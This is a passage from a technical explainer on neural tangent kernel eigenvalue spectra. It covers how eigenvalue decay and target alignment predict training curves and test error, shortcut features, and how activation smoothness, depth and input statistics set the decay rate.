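with α below 2 and β small. The exponential factor means that very few eigenvalues lie far below β. Above β the density is nearly a power law, and one can translate it into a decay exponent. The number of eigenvalues larger than λ is then proportional to λ^(−(α−1)), so λᵢ decays as i^(−1/(α−1)). An α of 1.5 corresponds to a = 2, and any α between 1 and 2 gives an exponent above 1, as on the sphere.

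Hodgkinson and colleagues then trained each network on the same 1,000 images until it classified all of them correctly. They left out the rest of CIFAR-10 because training on images outside the matrix would also have changed the spectrum. After training, the eigenvalue distribution had two bumps, each with an inverse-gamma shape. The upper tail stayed close to its shape at initialisation, and the main change was near zero. A single decay exponent no longer describes such a spectrum, and one fitted at initialisation would miss the lower bump. It is uncertain how much of the shape near zero would remain with more images, because the smallest eigenvalues of a 1,000-image sample depend most on the sample.

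## Predicting training time and test error from the spectrum and the target

The eigenvalues λᵢ and the target coefficients aᵢ are enough to draw the whole training curve of a network whose kernel stays fixed. Each step multiplies the error along mode i by (1 − ηλᵢ), and the loss is half the mean squared error, so after t steps

L(t) = ½ Σ aᵢ² (1 − ηλᵢ)^(2t) ≈ ½ Σ aᵢ² e^(−2ηλᵢt).

(If the network's initial output is nonzero, the aᵢ are the coefficients of the initial error.) Although each term falls exponentially, the sum usually doesn't.

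### From two power laws to a training curve

Suppose λᵢ = i^(−a) and aᵢ² = i^(−b), with b above 1 so that the target has finite variance. After t steps, the network has learned the modes with eigenvalues above roughly 1/(2ηt), which are the first (2ηt)^(1/a). The loss is then about half the sum of i^(−b) over the remaining modes, and a sum of i^(−b) from mode m onwards is roughly m^(−(b−1))/(b−1). The loss therefore falls as

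t^(−(b−1)/a).

Replacing the sum with an integral also gives the constant: L(t) ≈ (1/2a) Γ((b−1)/a) (2ηt)^(−(b−1)/a), where Γ is the gamma function.

For a = 2 and b = 4 the exponent is 3/2, so each tenfold reduction in the loss takes about 4.6 times as many steps. With η = 1, the loss drops from 0.54 to about 0.00008 in 100 steps. By then the network has learned roughly the first 14 modes. If the eigenvalues decayed with a = 4 instead, the exponent for the same target would be 3/4, and a tenfold reduction would take about 22 times as many steps.

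These values of a and b occur on the circle. For the two-layer ReLU kernel with a trained bias, the eigenvalue at odd frequency k falls as k⁻². The target's squared coefficients fall as k⁻⁴ for a triangle wave and as k⁻² for a square wave. These exponents are the same whether decay is measured by frequency or by mode count. The table gives the share of the target's variance not yet learned, with η = 1 and the whole circle as training data.

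| Target | b | Loss exponent | Left after 100 steps | Steps to 0.1% | Steps to 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triangle wave | 4 | 3/2 | 0.08% | about 90 | about 415 |
| Square wave | 2 | 1/2 | 5.6% | about 318,000 | about 32 million |

The two waves look alike and the kernel is the same, but a jump is far more expensive to fit than a corner.

*Explicit loss asymptotics in the gradient descent training of neural networks* (Velikanov and Yarotsky, 2021) derives such exponents for wide ReLU networks without assuming that the inputs are spread evenly over a circle or sphere. For inputs spread smoothly over a d-dimensional region, the paper obtains a = 1 + 1/d. If the target jumps across a smooth boundary, as a class label does, then b = 1 + 1/d and the loss falls as t^(−1/(d+1)). If the target is the output of a wide, randomly initialised ReLU network, then b = 1 + 3/d and the loss falls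 as t^(−3/(d+1)). A circle has d = 1, so the formula for a jump gives the exponent 1/2 found above for the square wave.

The numerical check used 10,000 points from a mixture of eight Gaussians in two and four dimensions, and a network of width 3,000. The eigenvalues, the coefficients and the loss all approached the predicted power laws. For a jump in four dimensions, the loss exponent is 1/5, so reducing the loss tenfold takes 100,000 times as many steps.

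They also fitted power laws to MNIST and found a ≈ 1.35, b ≈ 1.33 and a loss exponent of 0.26. The formula (b−1)/a gives 0.24, which is close, but small errors in an exponent matter a great deal in extrapolation. Reducing the loss tenfold takes about 7,000 times as many steps with an exponent of 0.26 and about 15,000 times as many with 0.24. The theory does not predict the values of a and b for MNIST, because the digits occupy far fewer dimensions than their 784 pixels.

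Most training uses random examples or small batches instead of the full gradient. In *Stochastic Optimization Under Power-Law Spectra*, De Sa, Ahle and colleagues (2026) proved that, for linear least squares, picking one random example at each step keeps the same exponent, and even the same leading constant, as using the full gradient. Their result assumes that each step is normalised by the length of the example and that the initial error is spread evenly over the parameters. They tested it on image features from a ResNet and text features from a Transformer.

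If the smallest eigenvalue λₙ is positive, the power law gives way to exponential decay after roughly 1/(ηλₙ) steps, where η is the learning rate. With λₙ ≈ n^(−a), that is about n^a/η steps, or a million for 1,000 examples, a = 2 and η = 1. Few training runs on large datasets last that long.

### Why the smallest eigenvalue is a poor guide

Many convergence proofs bound the loss by a multiple of e^(−ηλₙt), as if all the error were in the slowest mode. The bound is correct but nearly useless when λₙ is tiny. When Marreddy and Liu (2026), in *Label-NTK Alignments and A Tighter Convergence Bound in the NTK Regime*, trained a five-layer convolutional network on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, this bound stayed almost flat while the actual loss fell quickly.

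They explain the gap by how the labels line up with the modes. Leaving aside the top few eigenvalues, they found that the squared projection of the labels on an eigenvector scales as λᵢ², and that of the error (the network's output minus the labels) as λᵢ. Both relations held in the convolutional network and in a fully connected one, and they persisted during training. If the second relation holds at initialisation, the loss follows

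Σ λᵢ (1 − ηλᵢ)^(2t)

up to a constant factor (with eigenvalues in the convention used here). This sum tracked the measured training curves closely. It is also a special case of the power laws above. Squared coefficients proportional to λᵢ mean b = a, so the loss falls as t^(−(a−1)/a). The 2021 fits to MNIST, with a ≈ 1.35 and b ≈ 1.33, come very close to b = a.

The argument for the label relation starts from two inputs separated by a small angle θ. The eigenvalue for the difference between them is proportional to θ. If similar inputs have similar labels, the labels differ by at most a constant multiple of θ, so the squared projection is at most of order θ², or λ². This proves only an upper bound, and only for targets without jumps. The triangle wave satisfies the relation exactly, since b = 2a. The square wave has b = a, so its squared projections fall only in proportion to λᵢ.

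The network's random initial output may explain why the error decays more slowly than the labels. By Velikanov and Yarotsky's result for random networks, that output has b/a = (d+3)/(d+1), which is close to 1 in high dimensions. If the initial output is the cause, starting from an output of exactly zero would leave only the labels to fit, and with a = 1.35 the loss exponent would rise from 0.26 to 1.26. This is an inference from the exponents, and no experiment described here confirms it.

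The new bound has two weak points. Alignment was measured on batches of 100 images, so the measurements cover only the part of the spectrum that 100 points can resolve. The proof also still requires the width to grow with the inverse of the smallest eigenvalue, raised to at least the tenth power for one hidden layer. The sum therefore predicts the training curve well, but it does not guarantee that a network of practical width will follow that prediction.

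### Test error and the number of examples

Training to zero loss on n examples still leaves errors elsewhere. Bordelon and colleagues calculated the average test error of kernel regression from the same two ingredients, the eigenvalues and the target coefficients. In an equivalent form, their theory first finds a threshold c that satisfies

Σ λᵢ/(λᵢ + c) = n.

On average, the fitted function recovers a fraction λᵢ/(λᵢ + c) of the target's component along mode i. This fraction is close to one when λᵢ is far above c and close to zero when λᵢ is far below it. The equation requires the fractions to add up to the number of examples. Physicists call such an equation self-consistent, because c appears in every term and has no explicit formula. The sum falls steadily as c rises, so a computer finds c quickly. Many users of kernel regression add a ridge, a penalty of δ times the squared norm of the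 fitted function, to the summed squared error. This adds δ/c to the sum of fractions.

With c known, the mean squared test error, measured against the noise-free target, is

E = [Σ aᵢ² (c/(λᵢ + c))² + σ²γ] / (1 − γ), where γ = (1/n) Σ (λᵢ/(λᵢ + c))².

The term with σ², the variance of random noise in the labels, comes from Canatar, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2021), *Spectral bias and task-model alignment explain generalization in kernel regression*. Neither derivation is a rigorous proof for every kernel and dataset. Bordelon and colleagues averaged a numerator and a denominator separately, and got the same answer with the replica method, a technique from statistical physics.

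Take a = 2 and b = 4 again, with 100 noise-free examples and no ridge. The threshold is c ≈ 0.00024, so the fitted function recovers half of mode 64. The factor 1/(1 − γ) is about 2, and the test error is about 0.000006. In general, Bordelon and colleagues found that without a ridge the error falls as

n^(−min(b−1, 2a)).

Here the exponent is 3, so ten times as many examples reduce the error a thousandfold. A larger a would not change this, because a matters only when 2a is smaller than b − 1. Without noise, faster eigenvalue decay makes training slower but does not increase the number of examples needed, as long as the decay of the target coefficients stays the same. A fixed ridge divides the exponent by a once n exceeds roughly δ^(−1/(a−1)), which reduces it from 3 to 3/2 in this example.

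The threshold c plays the same role for the amount of data as 1/(2ηt) does for training time. Because c falls as n^(−a), training for much longer than n^a/η steps barely changes the test error.

Bordelon and colleagues showed that each additional training example also reduces the error by a larger percentage in modes with larger eigenvalues. On a sphere in d dimensions, all modes of the same degree share an eigenvalue, so learning happens in distinct stages when d is large. With a number of examples proportional to dᵏ, the kernel has learned the modes of degree below k, is still learning those of degree k, and has learned almost nothing of those above it.

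Their 2020 experiments tested this first in kernel regression with the infinite-width NTK of a four-layer ReLU network, where the error in each degree began to fall when n reached roughly the number of modes of that degree. They then trained a two-layer network of width 10,000 on single-degree targets in 30 dimensions, and a four-layer network of width 500 on similar targets. The four-layer network learned degree 2 only with more than 200 examples and did not learn degree 4 in the range tested. The theoretical curves closely matched the measured errors in all of these tests and on 8,000 MNIST digits. However, all the networks were wide and used the NTK parameterisation, so the tests provide little evidence about networks whose features change substantially.

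Noise changes the picture. For eigenvalues with decay exponent a and no ridge, γ approaches 1 − 1/a, and the noise contributes

(a − 1)σ²

to the test error however many examples there are. With a = 2, the contribution equals the noise variance itself. On a sphere in ten dimensions, where a = 1.11, it is only about a ninth of the noise variance. The constant is approximate in low dimensions. On the circle, the fitted function runs almost straight between neighbouring points, and averaging the noise along such lines gives ⅔σ² instead of σ². A kernel with fast eigenvalue decay is therefore a poor choice for noisy labels unless one adds a ridge or stops training early.

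Adding training data can temporarily increase the test error. Canatar and colleagues added noise with variance 0.5 to MNIST and CIFAR-10 labels and found that the test error of a Gaussian kernel rose to a peak before it fell. The bias, which is the error of the average prediction, fell steadily, so the peak came entirely from the variance between training sets. A larger ridge reduced such peaks. Target components along modes with zero eigenvalue have the same effect as noise. For the square wave and the circle kernel without a bias term, 19% of the target's variance lies in such modes. The test error ends above 19% because fitting training values that include these components distorts the learned function.

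### Comparing targets with the same kernel

Canatar and colleagues measure how well a target suits a kernel with the cumulative share

C(m) = (a₁² + … + aₘ²) / Σ aᵢ²,

which they call task–model alignment. If one target has a higher C(m) than another for every m, and the kernel and data are the same, then its noise-free test error, as a share of its variance, is lower at every sample size. The whole curve therefore contains more information than the single score for kernel–target alignment. For the circle kernel without a bias, the square wave reaches C = 0.81 by the third mode and never rises further, while cos 2φ stays at or near zero until frequency 2 and then reaches 1. The curves cross, so the ranking of the two targets depends on the amount of data.

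Canatar and colleagues used a two-layer NTK to compare two tasks, telling handwritten 0s from 1s and telling 8s from 9s. The eigenvalues were nearly the same for both tasks, but C rose faster for 0s and 1s, and the test error fell faster too. They found a similar result when they compared MNIST with CIFAR-10 under a Gaussian kernel. In these cases, someone looking only at the eigenvalues would have wrongly expected the tasks to be about equally hard.

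These tests all started from the eigenvectors of a kernel matrix on the dataset. Karkada, Turnbull and colleagues (2025) avoid that step in *Predicting kernel regression learning curves from only raw data statistics*. They approximate the eigenfunctions by Hermite polynomials, the natural polynomials for Gaussian data, and derive the eigenvalues from the covariance matrix of the inputs. Using these approximations and an expansion of the target in the same polynomials, they predicted kernel learning curves on CIFAR-5m (a much larger relative of CIFAR-10), SVHN house numbers and ImageNet. They proved the approximation for Gaussian data and found that real images are often close enough to Gaussian for it to work.

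### When the fastest modes carry the wrong feature

A low training loss and a well-aligned target do not ensure that a network has learned what its designer wanted. Suppose 95% of the waterbirds in a training set appear in front of water. The background then predicts most labels, and a network that relies on it will misclassify a waterbird photographed on land. Researchers call such a feature a shortcut.

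*Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (Lim, Kim and Moon, 2026) analyses shortcut features in linear networks on data that form Gaussian clusters. If the cluster centres have similar lengths, the directions of the larger clusters have larger eigenvalues. So when most examples share the shortcut, the network learns it first.

Longer training does not remove the imbalance. For centres at right angles to each other, each of length 1, Lim and colleagues found that the final weight on a cluster's direction has size

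π/(s² + π),

where π is here the cluster's share of the data and s² is the average variance within clusters. With s² = 0.5, a cluster with 95% of the data gets a weight of 0.66 and one with 5% gets 0.09. With s² = 0.001, the weights are 0.999 and 0.98. The scatter within clusters therefore makes the shortcut dominate the final function, which is the best linear fit to the biased data and does not depend on the order of learning. Penalising large outputs, a common remedy, does not move the decision boundary when the loss is squared error.

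They then examined a pretrained ResNet-18 on Waterbirds and on CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits. The CelebA task was to recognise blonde hair, and most of the blonde people were women. Kernel–target alignment, measured with the empirical NTK on 500 training images, was higher for the shortcut labels than for the true labels. The network's test predictions also agreed better with the shortcut labels, but this is weak evidence because the researchers had chosen those labels by inspecting the network's predictions. A cleaner test used MNIST digits with a small patch in one corner as the shortcut. The shortcut's alignment increased as the patch grew from 1 × 1 to 7 × 7 pixels.

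Anyone who suspects a shortcut can run the same comparison before training by labelling each image for the suspected feature and computing the alignment of both those labels and the true ones. This comparison can miss some shortcuts. Lim and colleagues report that a stronger shortcut can hide a weaker one. A cluster with a short centre can also have a small eigenvalue and still strongly influence the final decision.

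### When the kernel moves or the power law fails

When the kernel changes a lot during training, predictions of the order of learning seem to be more reliable than predictions of its speed. Karkada and colleagues found that fully connected networks in the feature-learning regime still learned Hermite polynomials in the predicted order. Velikanov and Yarotsky showed that in a broad class of two-layer ReLU networks that learn features, the kernel's eigenvalues and eigenfunctions change but its decay exponent stays at 1 + 1/d. For these networks, their loss formula applies only late in training, when the kernel has nearly stopped changing. Feature learning can also change the loss exponent, which matters most when scaling up a network.

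Recomputing the kernel during training is one way to detect the problem. *Spectral Reach* (2026) uses a version of kernel–target alignment that replaces the target with the gradient of the loss with respect to the outputs. For squared loss, this gradient is proportional to the current error. The score shows whether current progress comes from large or small eigenvalues. If the score departs early from the value the initial kernel predicts, the rest of the predicted curve is suspect.

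A fitted power-law exponent can give poor predictions even when the kernel stays fixed. In *Power-Law Spectrum of the Random Feature Model* (2026), every layer of the networks tested had a spectrum close to a power law between the 11th and the 200th eigenvalue, but the exponent varied between layers in ways that depended on architecture and training. Velikanov and Yarotsky found that as the dimension grows, the NTK spectrum takes more modes to reach its final power law, so a network may finish training before it learns the modes that follow that law.

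A sphere in 30 dimensions has 464 modes of degree 2 and 4,930 of degree 3, so a test-error curve measured with 500 to 1,000 examples gives little indication of how much several thousand would reduce the error. In such cases, putting the measured eigenvalues and coefficients directly into the sums for L(t) and E is safer than fitting a and b, because the sums don't assume a power law. Their accuracy is still limited by the smallest eigenvalues that the sample can resolve.

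## How activation function, depth and data set the decay of the eigenvalues

The predictions so far took the decay exponent a as given. Bietti and Bach proved in 2020 that, for a fully connected network whose inputs cover a sphere evenly, the exponent depends only on how smooth the kernel is where its two inputs are identical and where they are opposite. Their theorem implies that extra ReLU layers leave the exponent unchanged, while a smoother activation raises it. Real images do not cover a sphere evenly, and much of the decay in their spectra comes from the images themselves.

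### Corners in the kernel

The circle is the easiest place to see why the two ends matter. There the eigenvalue at frequency k is the average of κ(θ) cos kθ over angles from 0 to π, and integrating by parts twice gives, for large k,

λₖ ≈ [(−1)ᵏ κ′(π) − κ′(0)] / (πk²).

The kernel takes the same value at θ and −θ, so it has a corner at θ = 0 if its slope there is nonzero. For the two-layer ReLU kernel without biases, κ′(0) = −1/π and κ′(π) = 1/π. The contributions from the corners at 0 and π add at even frequencies, where λₖ ≈ 2/(π²k²), and cancel at odd ones, which produces the parity gap found earlier by direct integration. Adding a trained bias changes the slopes to −2/π at 0 and 0 at π, so the eigenvalue becomes about 2/(π²k²) at every frequency. If both slopes were zero, integrating by parts twice more would show that the eigenvalues fall at least as fast as k⁻⁴.

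The theorem of Bietti and Bach extends this to inputs on the unit sphere in d dimensions. Treat the kernel as a function of the cosine of the angle between the inputs, and let h be the gap between that cosine and 1 (for nearly identical inputs) or −1 (for nearly opposite ones). Suppose that the kernel equals a polynomial in h plus c₊h^ν near the first end, and another polynomial plus c₋h^ν near the second, up to smaller terms, where ν is not a whole number. Then

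λₖ ≈ (c₊ + c₋) C k^(−d−2ν+1) for even k,

λₖ ≈ (c₊ − c₋) C k^(−d−2ν+1) for odd k,

where C depends only on d and ν. Since h = 1 − cos θ ≈ θ²/2, a corner in the angle is a term in h^(1/2), and the eigenvalues then decay as k^(−d). If the kernel has no such term at either end, they fall faster than any power of k. The theorem also requires the kernel to be infinitely smooth between the two ends and its expansions to survive differentiation, and both conditions hold for the ReLU kernels below.

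The proof again uses integration by parts, this time with the differential equation for Legendre polynomials. Each round divides the integral by k(k + d − 2), and the rounds can continue until the non-smooth term keeps the boundary terms from vanishing. The resulting bound is too weak by a factor of k². Bietti and Bach therefore subtract functions built from (1 − u²)^ν, where u is the cosine. These functions have the same non-smooth terms, and their eigenvalues can be calculated exactly. The remainder is smoother, so the weak bound suffices for it.

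### Why extra ReLU layers keep the exponent

On the sphere, two functions generate every ReLU kernel. They are the doubled averages from the recursion, κ₀ for the activation's derivative and κ₁ for the activation itself. For nearly identical inputs,

κ₀(1 − h) ≈ 1 − (√2/π) h^(1/2),

κ₁(1 − h) ≈ 1 − h + (2√2/3π) h^(3/2).

A ReLU layer replaces the cosine between two inputs with κ₁ of that cosine. A cosine of 1 − h stays 1 − h after the layer, apart from a much smaller correction. κ₀ therefore acts on a cosine close to 1 − h and produces the same h^(1/2) term, no matter how many layers come first.

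The recursion also gives the coefficient of that term. At identical inputs the kernel of ℓ − 1 layers equals ℓ − 1. Adding layer ℓ multiplies this kernel by κ₀, which subtracts a further (ℓ − 1)(√2/π)h^(1/2). After L layers the coefficients sum to (√2/π)(1 + 2 + … + (L − 1)) = (√2/π)L(L − 1)/2. The eigenvalues therefore decay as k^(−d) at every depth, with a constant that grows quadratically in L. Dividing the kernel by L, so that it equals 1 at identical inputs, makes the constant grow linearly instead.

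At the opposite end the corner fades, because each layer raises the cosine between opposite inputs, from −1 to 0, then 0.32, then 0.49. Putting both coefficients into the theorem gives these constants for the circle, without biases:

| Layers | λₖπ²k², even k | λₖπ²k², odd k | Even k, kernel divided by L | Odd k, kernel divided by L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 3.5 | 2.5 | 1.17 | 0.83 |
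| 4 | 6.3 | 5.7 | 1.58 | 1.42 |
| 5 | 10.2 | 9.8 | 2.04 | 1.96 |

A third layer restores the missing odd frequencies even without biases, and by five layers the gap between odd and even frequencies is only 4%. Otherwise, depth changes the eigenvalues only by a constant factor. In ten dimensions, doubling the frequency multiplies the number of training steps by about 1,024, whether the network has three layers or twenty. The function space is also the same for all networks with three or more layers, and for two-layer networks with a trained bias.

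These constants describe only the tail of the spectrum. On the circle, the eigenvalues sum to L while the tail constant grows like L², so the power law must start at higher frequencies in deeper networks. Depth also changes the few largest eigenvalues, which the theorem does not cover.

If only the output weights are trained and the others keep their random initial values, the kernel is the covariance Σ from the recursion, called the random-feature kernel. For ReLU, its first non-smooth term is h^(3/2), so its eigenvalues fall as k^(−d−2), again at every depth. *Phase Transition from Random Features to Fully Trainable Networks* (2026) derives this rate for two-layer networks with biases and combines it with the number of modes at each frequency to get a decay exponent of (d + 2)/(d − 1). Training the inner weights as well therefore slows the decay from k^(−d−2) to k^(−d), which makes high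 frequencies easier to learn.

### Smoother and rougher activations

Holzmüller and Schölpple (2025), in *Beyond ReLU*, extended the result to activations that are infinitely smooth everywhere except at zero. Let s be the order of the first derivative that jumps at zero. For ReLU s = 1, because its slope jumps from 0 to 1. If the network has trained biases, or at least three layers and an activation that is neither even nor odd, its NTK eigenvalues fall as

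k^(−(d + 2s − 2))

at every depth. The function space consists of functions with d/2 + s − 1 derivatives in the Sobolev sense.

| Activation | s | Decay by frequency | Decay exponent a, d = 2 | Decay exponent a, d = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, leaky ReLU, SELU | 1 | k^(−d) | 2 | 1.11 |
| Squared ReLU; ELU with matching slopes at zero | 2 | k^(−d−2) | 4 | 1.33 |
| Cubed ReLU | 3 | k^(−d−4) | 6 | 1.56 |
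| tanh, sigmoid, GELU, SiLU | none | faster than any power | – | – |

Leaky ReLU keeps a small slope for negative inputs, ELU and SELU replace the negative side with an exponential curve, and GELU and SiLU are smooth relatives of ReLU. The decay exponent depends on how many derivatives match on either side of zero. SELU looks smoother than ReLU but has the same exponent, because its slope also jumps at zero. Each additional matching derivative makes frequency 10 about a hundred times slower to learn relative to low frequencies. In high dimensions, the exponent with respect to mode count hardly changes, because most of the decay there comes from the number of modes at each frequency.

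For smooth activations, the eigenvalues decay faster than any power of the frequency k, but the exact rate depends on the activation. *Characterizing the Spectrum of the NTK via a Power Series Expansion* bounds the eigenvalues of a two-layer tanh network by a power of k times exp(−π√k/2). On the ordinary sphere, this bound falls about 20,000-fold between frequencies 25 and 100, while the ReLU eigenvalues fall 64-fold. A Gaussian activation gives even faster, geometric decay. The function space of a tanh network with biases contains every polynomial, and all functions in it are infinitely differentiable.

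Depth changes the decay for two kinds of activation. With a polynomial activation of degree m and trained biases, Holzmüller and Schölpple found that the function space of an L-layer network is exactly the polynomials of degree up to m^(L−1). With a squaring activation (m = 2), a two-layer network can learn polynomials of degree up to 2 and a five-layer network up to 16. The eigenvalues for higher degrees are zero.

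The other exception is the step activation, which outputs 1 for positive inputs and 0 otherwise. Each layer applies κ₀ to the cosine, which turns a gap of h into one proportional to √h, so nearly identical inputs move much further apart. After L layers the non-smooth term is h^(1/2^(L−1)). The random-feature eigenvalues fall as k^(−d) for two layers, k^(−d+1/2) for three and k^(−d+3/4) for four, approaching k^(−(d−1)), a rate at which their sum would diverge. Depth enlarges the function space here, but Bietti and Bach note that the gain is hard to use. The step function has zero slope almost everywhere, so gradient descent cannot train the inner weights, and the NTK is not well defined.

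How smooth the activation function should be depends on the target. On the circle, the formula (b − 1)/a from the previous section gives a loss exponent of 1/2 for a square wave under ReLU and 1/4 under squared ReLU. Reducing the loss tenfold takes 100 times as many steps with ReLU and 10,000 times as many with squared ReLU. Squared ReLU has the advantage when the target is very smooth and the data are noise-free. The test error can fall no faster than n^(−2a), which is n⁻⁴ for ReLU and n⁻⁸ for squared ReLU.

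Experiments suggest that the best rate of eigenvalue decay depends on how smooth the target function is. In 2020 Bietti and Bach used kernel regression to fit a discontinuous function on the sphere in four dimensions. All their kernels did about equally well when the ridge could become very small. When they kept the ridge above a minimum, to imitate a limited training budget, the NTK, whose eigenvalues decay slowly, did better than the random-feature kernels on large samples. In *Neural Spectral Bias and Conformal Correlators I*, Ghosh, Kumar and colleagues (2026) reconstructed smooth functions from theoretical physics using symmetry constraints and a single known value. Small tanh and GELU networks came within a few percent of the known answers, whereas ReLU networks gave rougher and less accurate functions. Infinitely many functions satisfied the constraints, so the result depended heavily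 on which ones the network tended to learn.

### The Laplace kernel and a test of depth

The Laplace kernel, exp(−c‖x − x′‖), has the same corner as the ReLU kernel, although it is much older and involves no network. On the sphere, ‖x − x′‖ = √(2h), so the kernel is approximately 1 − c√(2h) for small h, and its eigenvalues also decay as k^(−d).

Chen and Xu (2020), in *Deep Neural Tangent Kernel and Laplace Kernel Have the Same RKHS*, proved that on the sphere the Laplace kernel and the NTK of a ReLU network with biases have the same function space, at any depth. Geifman and others had already shown that the Laplace space lies inside the NTK space. To prove the reverse, Chen and Xu expanded both kernels in powers of the cosine of the angle between inputs. The coefficient of the n-th power falls as n^(−3/2) for the Laplace kernel and at least as fast for the NTK. Some multiple of the Laplace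 kernel therefore has larger coefficients than the NTK at every power, which implies that the Laplace space contains the NTK space.

Two kernels that share a function space can still differ in their norms, by a constant factor, and in their large eigenvalues, which matter most for small samples. The k^(−d) decay is also not especially favourable. Raising the distance in the Laplace kernel to a power below 1 gives a sharper peak and a larger function space, and Chen and Xu cite experiments from 2020 in which kernels of this family slightly outperformed the NTK.

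In 2020, Bietti and Bach tested the effect of depth with kernel ridge regression on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. They trained on 50,000 images, chose the ridge parameter on another 10,000 and averaged the results over five random splits. The table gives test accuracy in percent.

| Layers | MNIST, NTK | MNIST, random features | Fashion-MNIST, NTK | Fashion-MNIST, random features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
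| 2 | 98.49 | 98.60 | 90.65 | 90.75 |
| 3 | 98.53 | 98.67 | 90.62 | 90.87 |
| 4 | 98.49 | 98.66 | 90.55 | 90.89 |
| 5 | 98.46 | 98.65 | 90.50 | 90.88 |

The Laplace kernel with c = 1 reached 98.39% accuracy on MNIST and 90.38% on Fashion-MNIST. The NTK's accuracy varied across depths by 0.07 percentage points on MNIST and 0.15 on Fashion-MNIST, with standard errors of up to 0.02 and 0.08. The random-feature kernels were slightly better in every case, perhaps because these targets are smooth enough to benefit from faster eigenvalue decay. Choosing a separate ridge for each kernel may have hidden some of the effect of the constants. The experiment trained no networks, so it cannot rule out that depth helps through feature learning.

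### Inputs that do not lie on a sphere

Pictures of digits and clothes do not cover a sphere evenly, so the theorem does not strictly apply to this test. Li, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *On the Eigenvalue Decay Rates of a Class of Neural-Network Related Kernel*, removed much of the restriction. For ReLU networks with at least two hidden layers and a bias in the first, they proved that

λᵢ ∝ i^(−(d+1)/d)

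for inputs in d dimensions with almost any probability density, as long as it falls off fast enough at large distances. Velikanov and Yarotsky had obtained the same exponent, 1 + 1/d, for inputs in a bounded region.

The proof reduces the general case to the sphere. A bias acts like an extra input that always equals 1, so the proof appends a 1 to each input vector and rescales the result to unit length. This maps the whole d-dimensional space onto half of a sphere in d + 1 dimensions. The kernel there is the same as the sphere's, apart from factors that depend on the length of each input and are equivalent to a change in the density. Li and colleagues then show that keeping only part of the sphere, or reweighting it, changes the eigenvalues only by bounded factors. Their argument also works for leaky ReLU, powers of ReLU and any other network whose kernel can be converted in the same way.

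The exponent also determines how well early stopping can work. For noisy data and a target in the kernel's function space, Li and colleagues proved that a sufficiently wide network reaches a squared error of order

n^(−(d+1)/(2d+1))

if ηt, the learning rate times the number of steps, grows as n^((d+1)/(2d+1)). No method has a better rate over all such targets. In one dimension the exponent is 2/3, and in ten it is 0.52. Checking a geometric series of stopping times on held-out data achieves the same rate without knowledge of how smooth the target is. For noisy target values and inputs spread evenly over a sphere of fixed dimension, they also proved that training to the end gives an error that falls more slowly than any power of n.

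Assuming a density in d dimensions still excludes data that lie on a lower-dimensional set, as images probably do. Velikanov and Yarotsky's fit of a ≈ 1.35 for MNIST would correspond to about three dimensions under the formula 1 + 1/d. That seems too few for handwritten digits, which suggests that something other than the kernel's corner sets the decay over the measurable range.

### Decay inherited from the data

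For inputs of unit length, the infinite-width NTK is a power series in their inner products,

Θ(x, x′) = c₀ + c₁(x·x′) + c₂(x·x′)² + …,

and none of the coefficients is negative. The activation and depth determine the coefficients, and the data determine the inner products. *Characterizing the Spectrum of the NTK via a Power Series Expansion* gives a recursion for the coefficients at any depth. In a two-layer network without an input bias, cₚ for p ≥ 1 is proportional to (1 + p)μₚ², where μₚ is the component of the activation along the p-th Hermite polynomial.

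The early terms make up most of the sum of the coefficients. For a two-layer ReLU network with a bias on the output, the constant term accounts for 44% of the sum, the linear term 33% and the quadratic term 16%. For tanh, the constant term accounts for 41% and the linear term 50%. The constant term produces one large eigenvalue, whose eigenvector is nearly constant across the training set. Most of the rest of the kernel is the linear term, which is a multiple of the matrix of inner products between the inputs, so the spectrum of that matrix largely determines the rest of the NTK's spectrum.

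The paper quantifies this with a bound on the effective rank (the sum of the eigenvalues divided by the largest). Without the constant term, the kernel's effective rank is at most (c₁ + c₂ + …)/c₁ times that of the inner-product matrix, a factor of about 1.7 for ReLU and 1.2 for tanh. A 2022 check used networks of width 500 on 200 inputs at a time. The NTK spectrum fell steeply on Caltech101 photographs, whose inner-product matrix has a few large eigenvalues, but much more gradually after the first eigenvalue on Gaussian noise with no preferred direction.

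Effective rank describes the top of the spectrum but does not determine the decay exponent. For arbitrary points on the sphere, the paper also bounds the smaller eigenvalues, and these bounds fall faster when the data matrix has lower rank. However, its bound for power-law coefficients applies only when the coefficients fall faster than p^(−2), so it does not cover ReLU, whose coefficients fall as p^(−3/2).

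*Power-Law Spectrum of the Random Feature Model* addresses the exponent directly. It considers Gaussian inputs whose covariance matrix has eigenvalues proportional to j^(−a), with a above 1. A layer of random weights and a polynomial activation of degree p turns each input into a vector of features. Up to nearly the number of features, the j-th eigenvalue of their covariance is of order

(log^(p−1)(j + 1) / j)^a.

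The kernel eigenvalues decay with the same exponent as the input eigenvalues, apart from a logarithmic factor that a rough count explains. Multiplying p input components gives a feature whose variance is a product of p input eigenvalues, (j₁j₂⋯jₚ)^(−a). The number of ways to choose indices whose product is at most X grows like X log^(p−1) X, only slightly faster than X, so the eigenvalues become slightly denser but decay at the same power.

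On finite data, the logarithm shows up as a smaller fitted exponent. With a = 1.31 and activations of degree 2 or 3, a power law fitted from the 11th to the 200th eigenvalue had an exponent between 1.06 and 1.17. CIFAR-10 images, with an input exponent of 1.35, showed similar flattening in randomly initialised networks. Fully connected networks flattened the spectrum slowly, layer by layer, while the layers of a ResNet-20 had exponents between 1.13 and 1.34. Training reversed the effect in the last layer, where the exponent was 1.40 for ResNet-20, 1.46 for a plain convolutional network and 1.53 for a fully connected one.

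These spectra are of feature covariances, whose nonzero eigenvalues equal those of the kernel that the features define. For the last hidden layer, they therefore give the output weights' part of the NTK but leave out the inner weights' part. The theorem also covers only polynomial activations, although in the experiments the larger eigenvalues of ReLU features followed the same power law. Replacing real images with Gaussian noise of the same covariance changed the ReLU spectrum by only a few percent.

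The two accounts of decay are compatible. When inputs are spread evenly over a sphere, their covariance has no preferred directions, so the decay depends only on the kernel's smoothness. If the input covariance itself follows a power law, that law can determine the decay over the first hundreds or thousands of modes, and the activation's smoothness matters mainly for later modes. Replacing ReLU with tanh on image data should therefore change the measurable spectrum less than the theorems for the sphere suggest. Preprocessing that alters the input covariance may change it more than switching activations does.

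### Residual and convolutional networks

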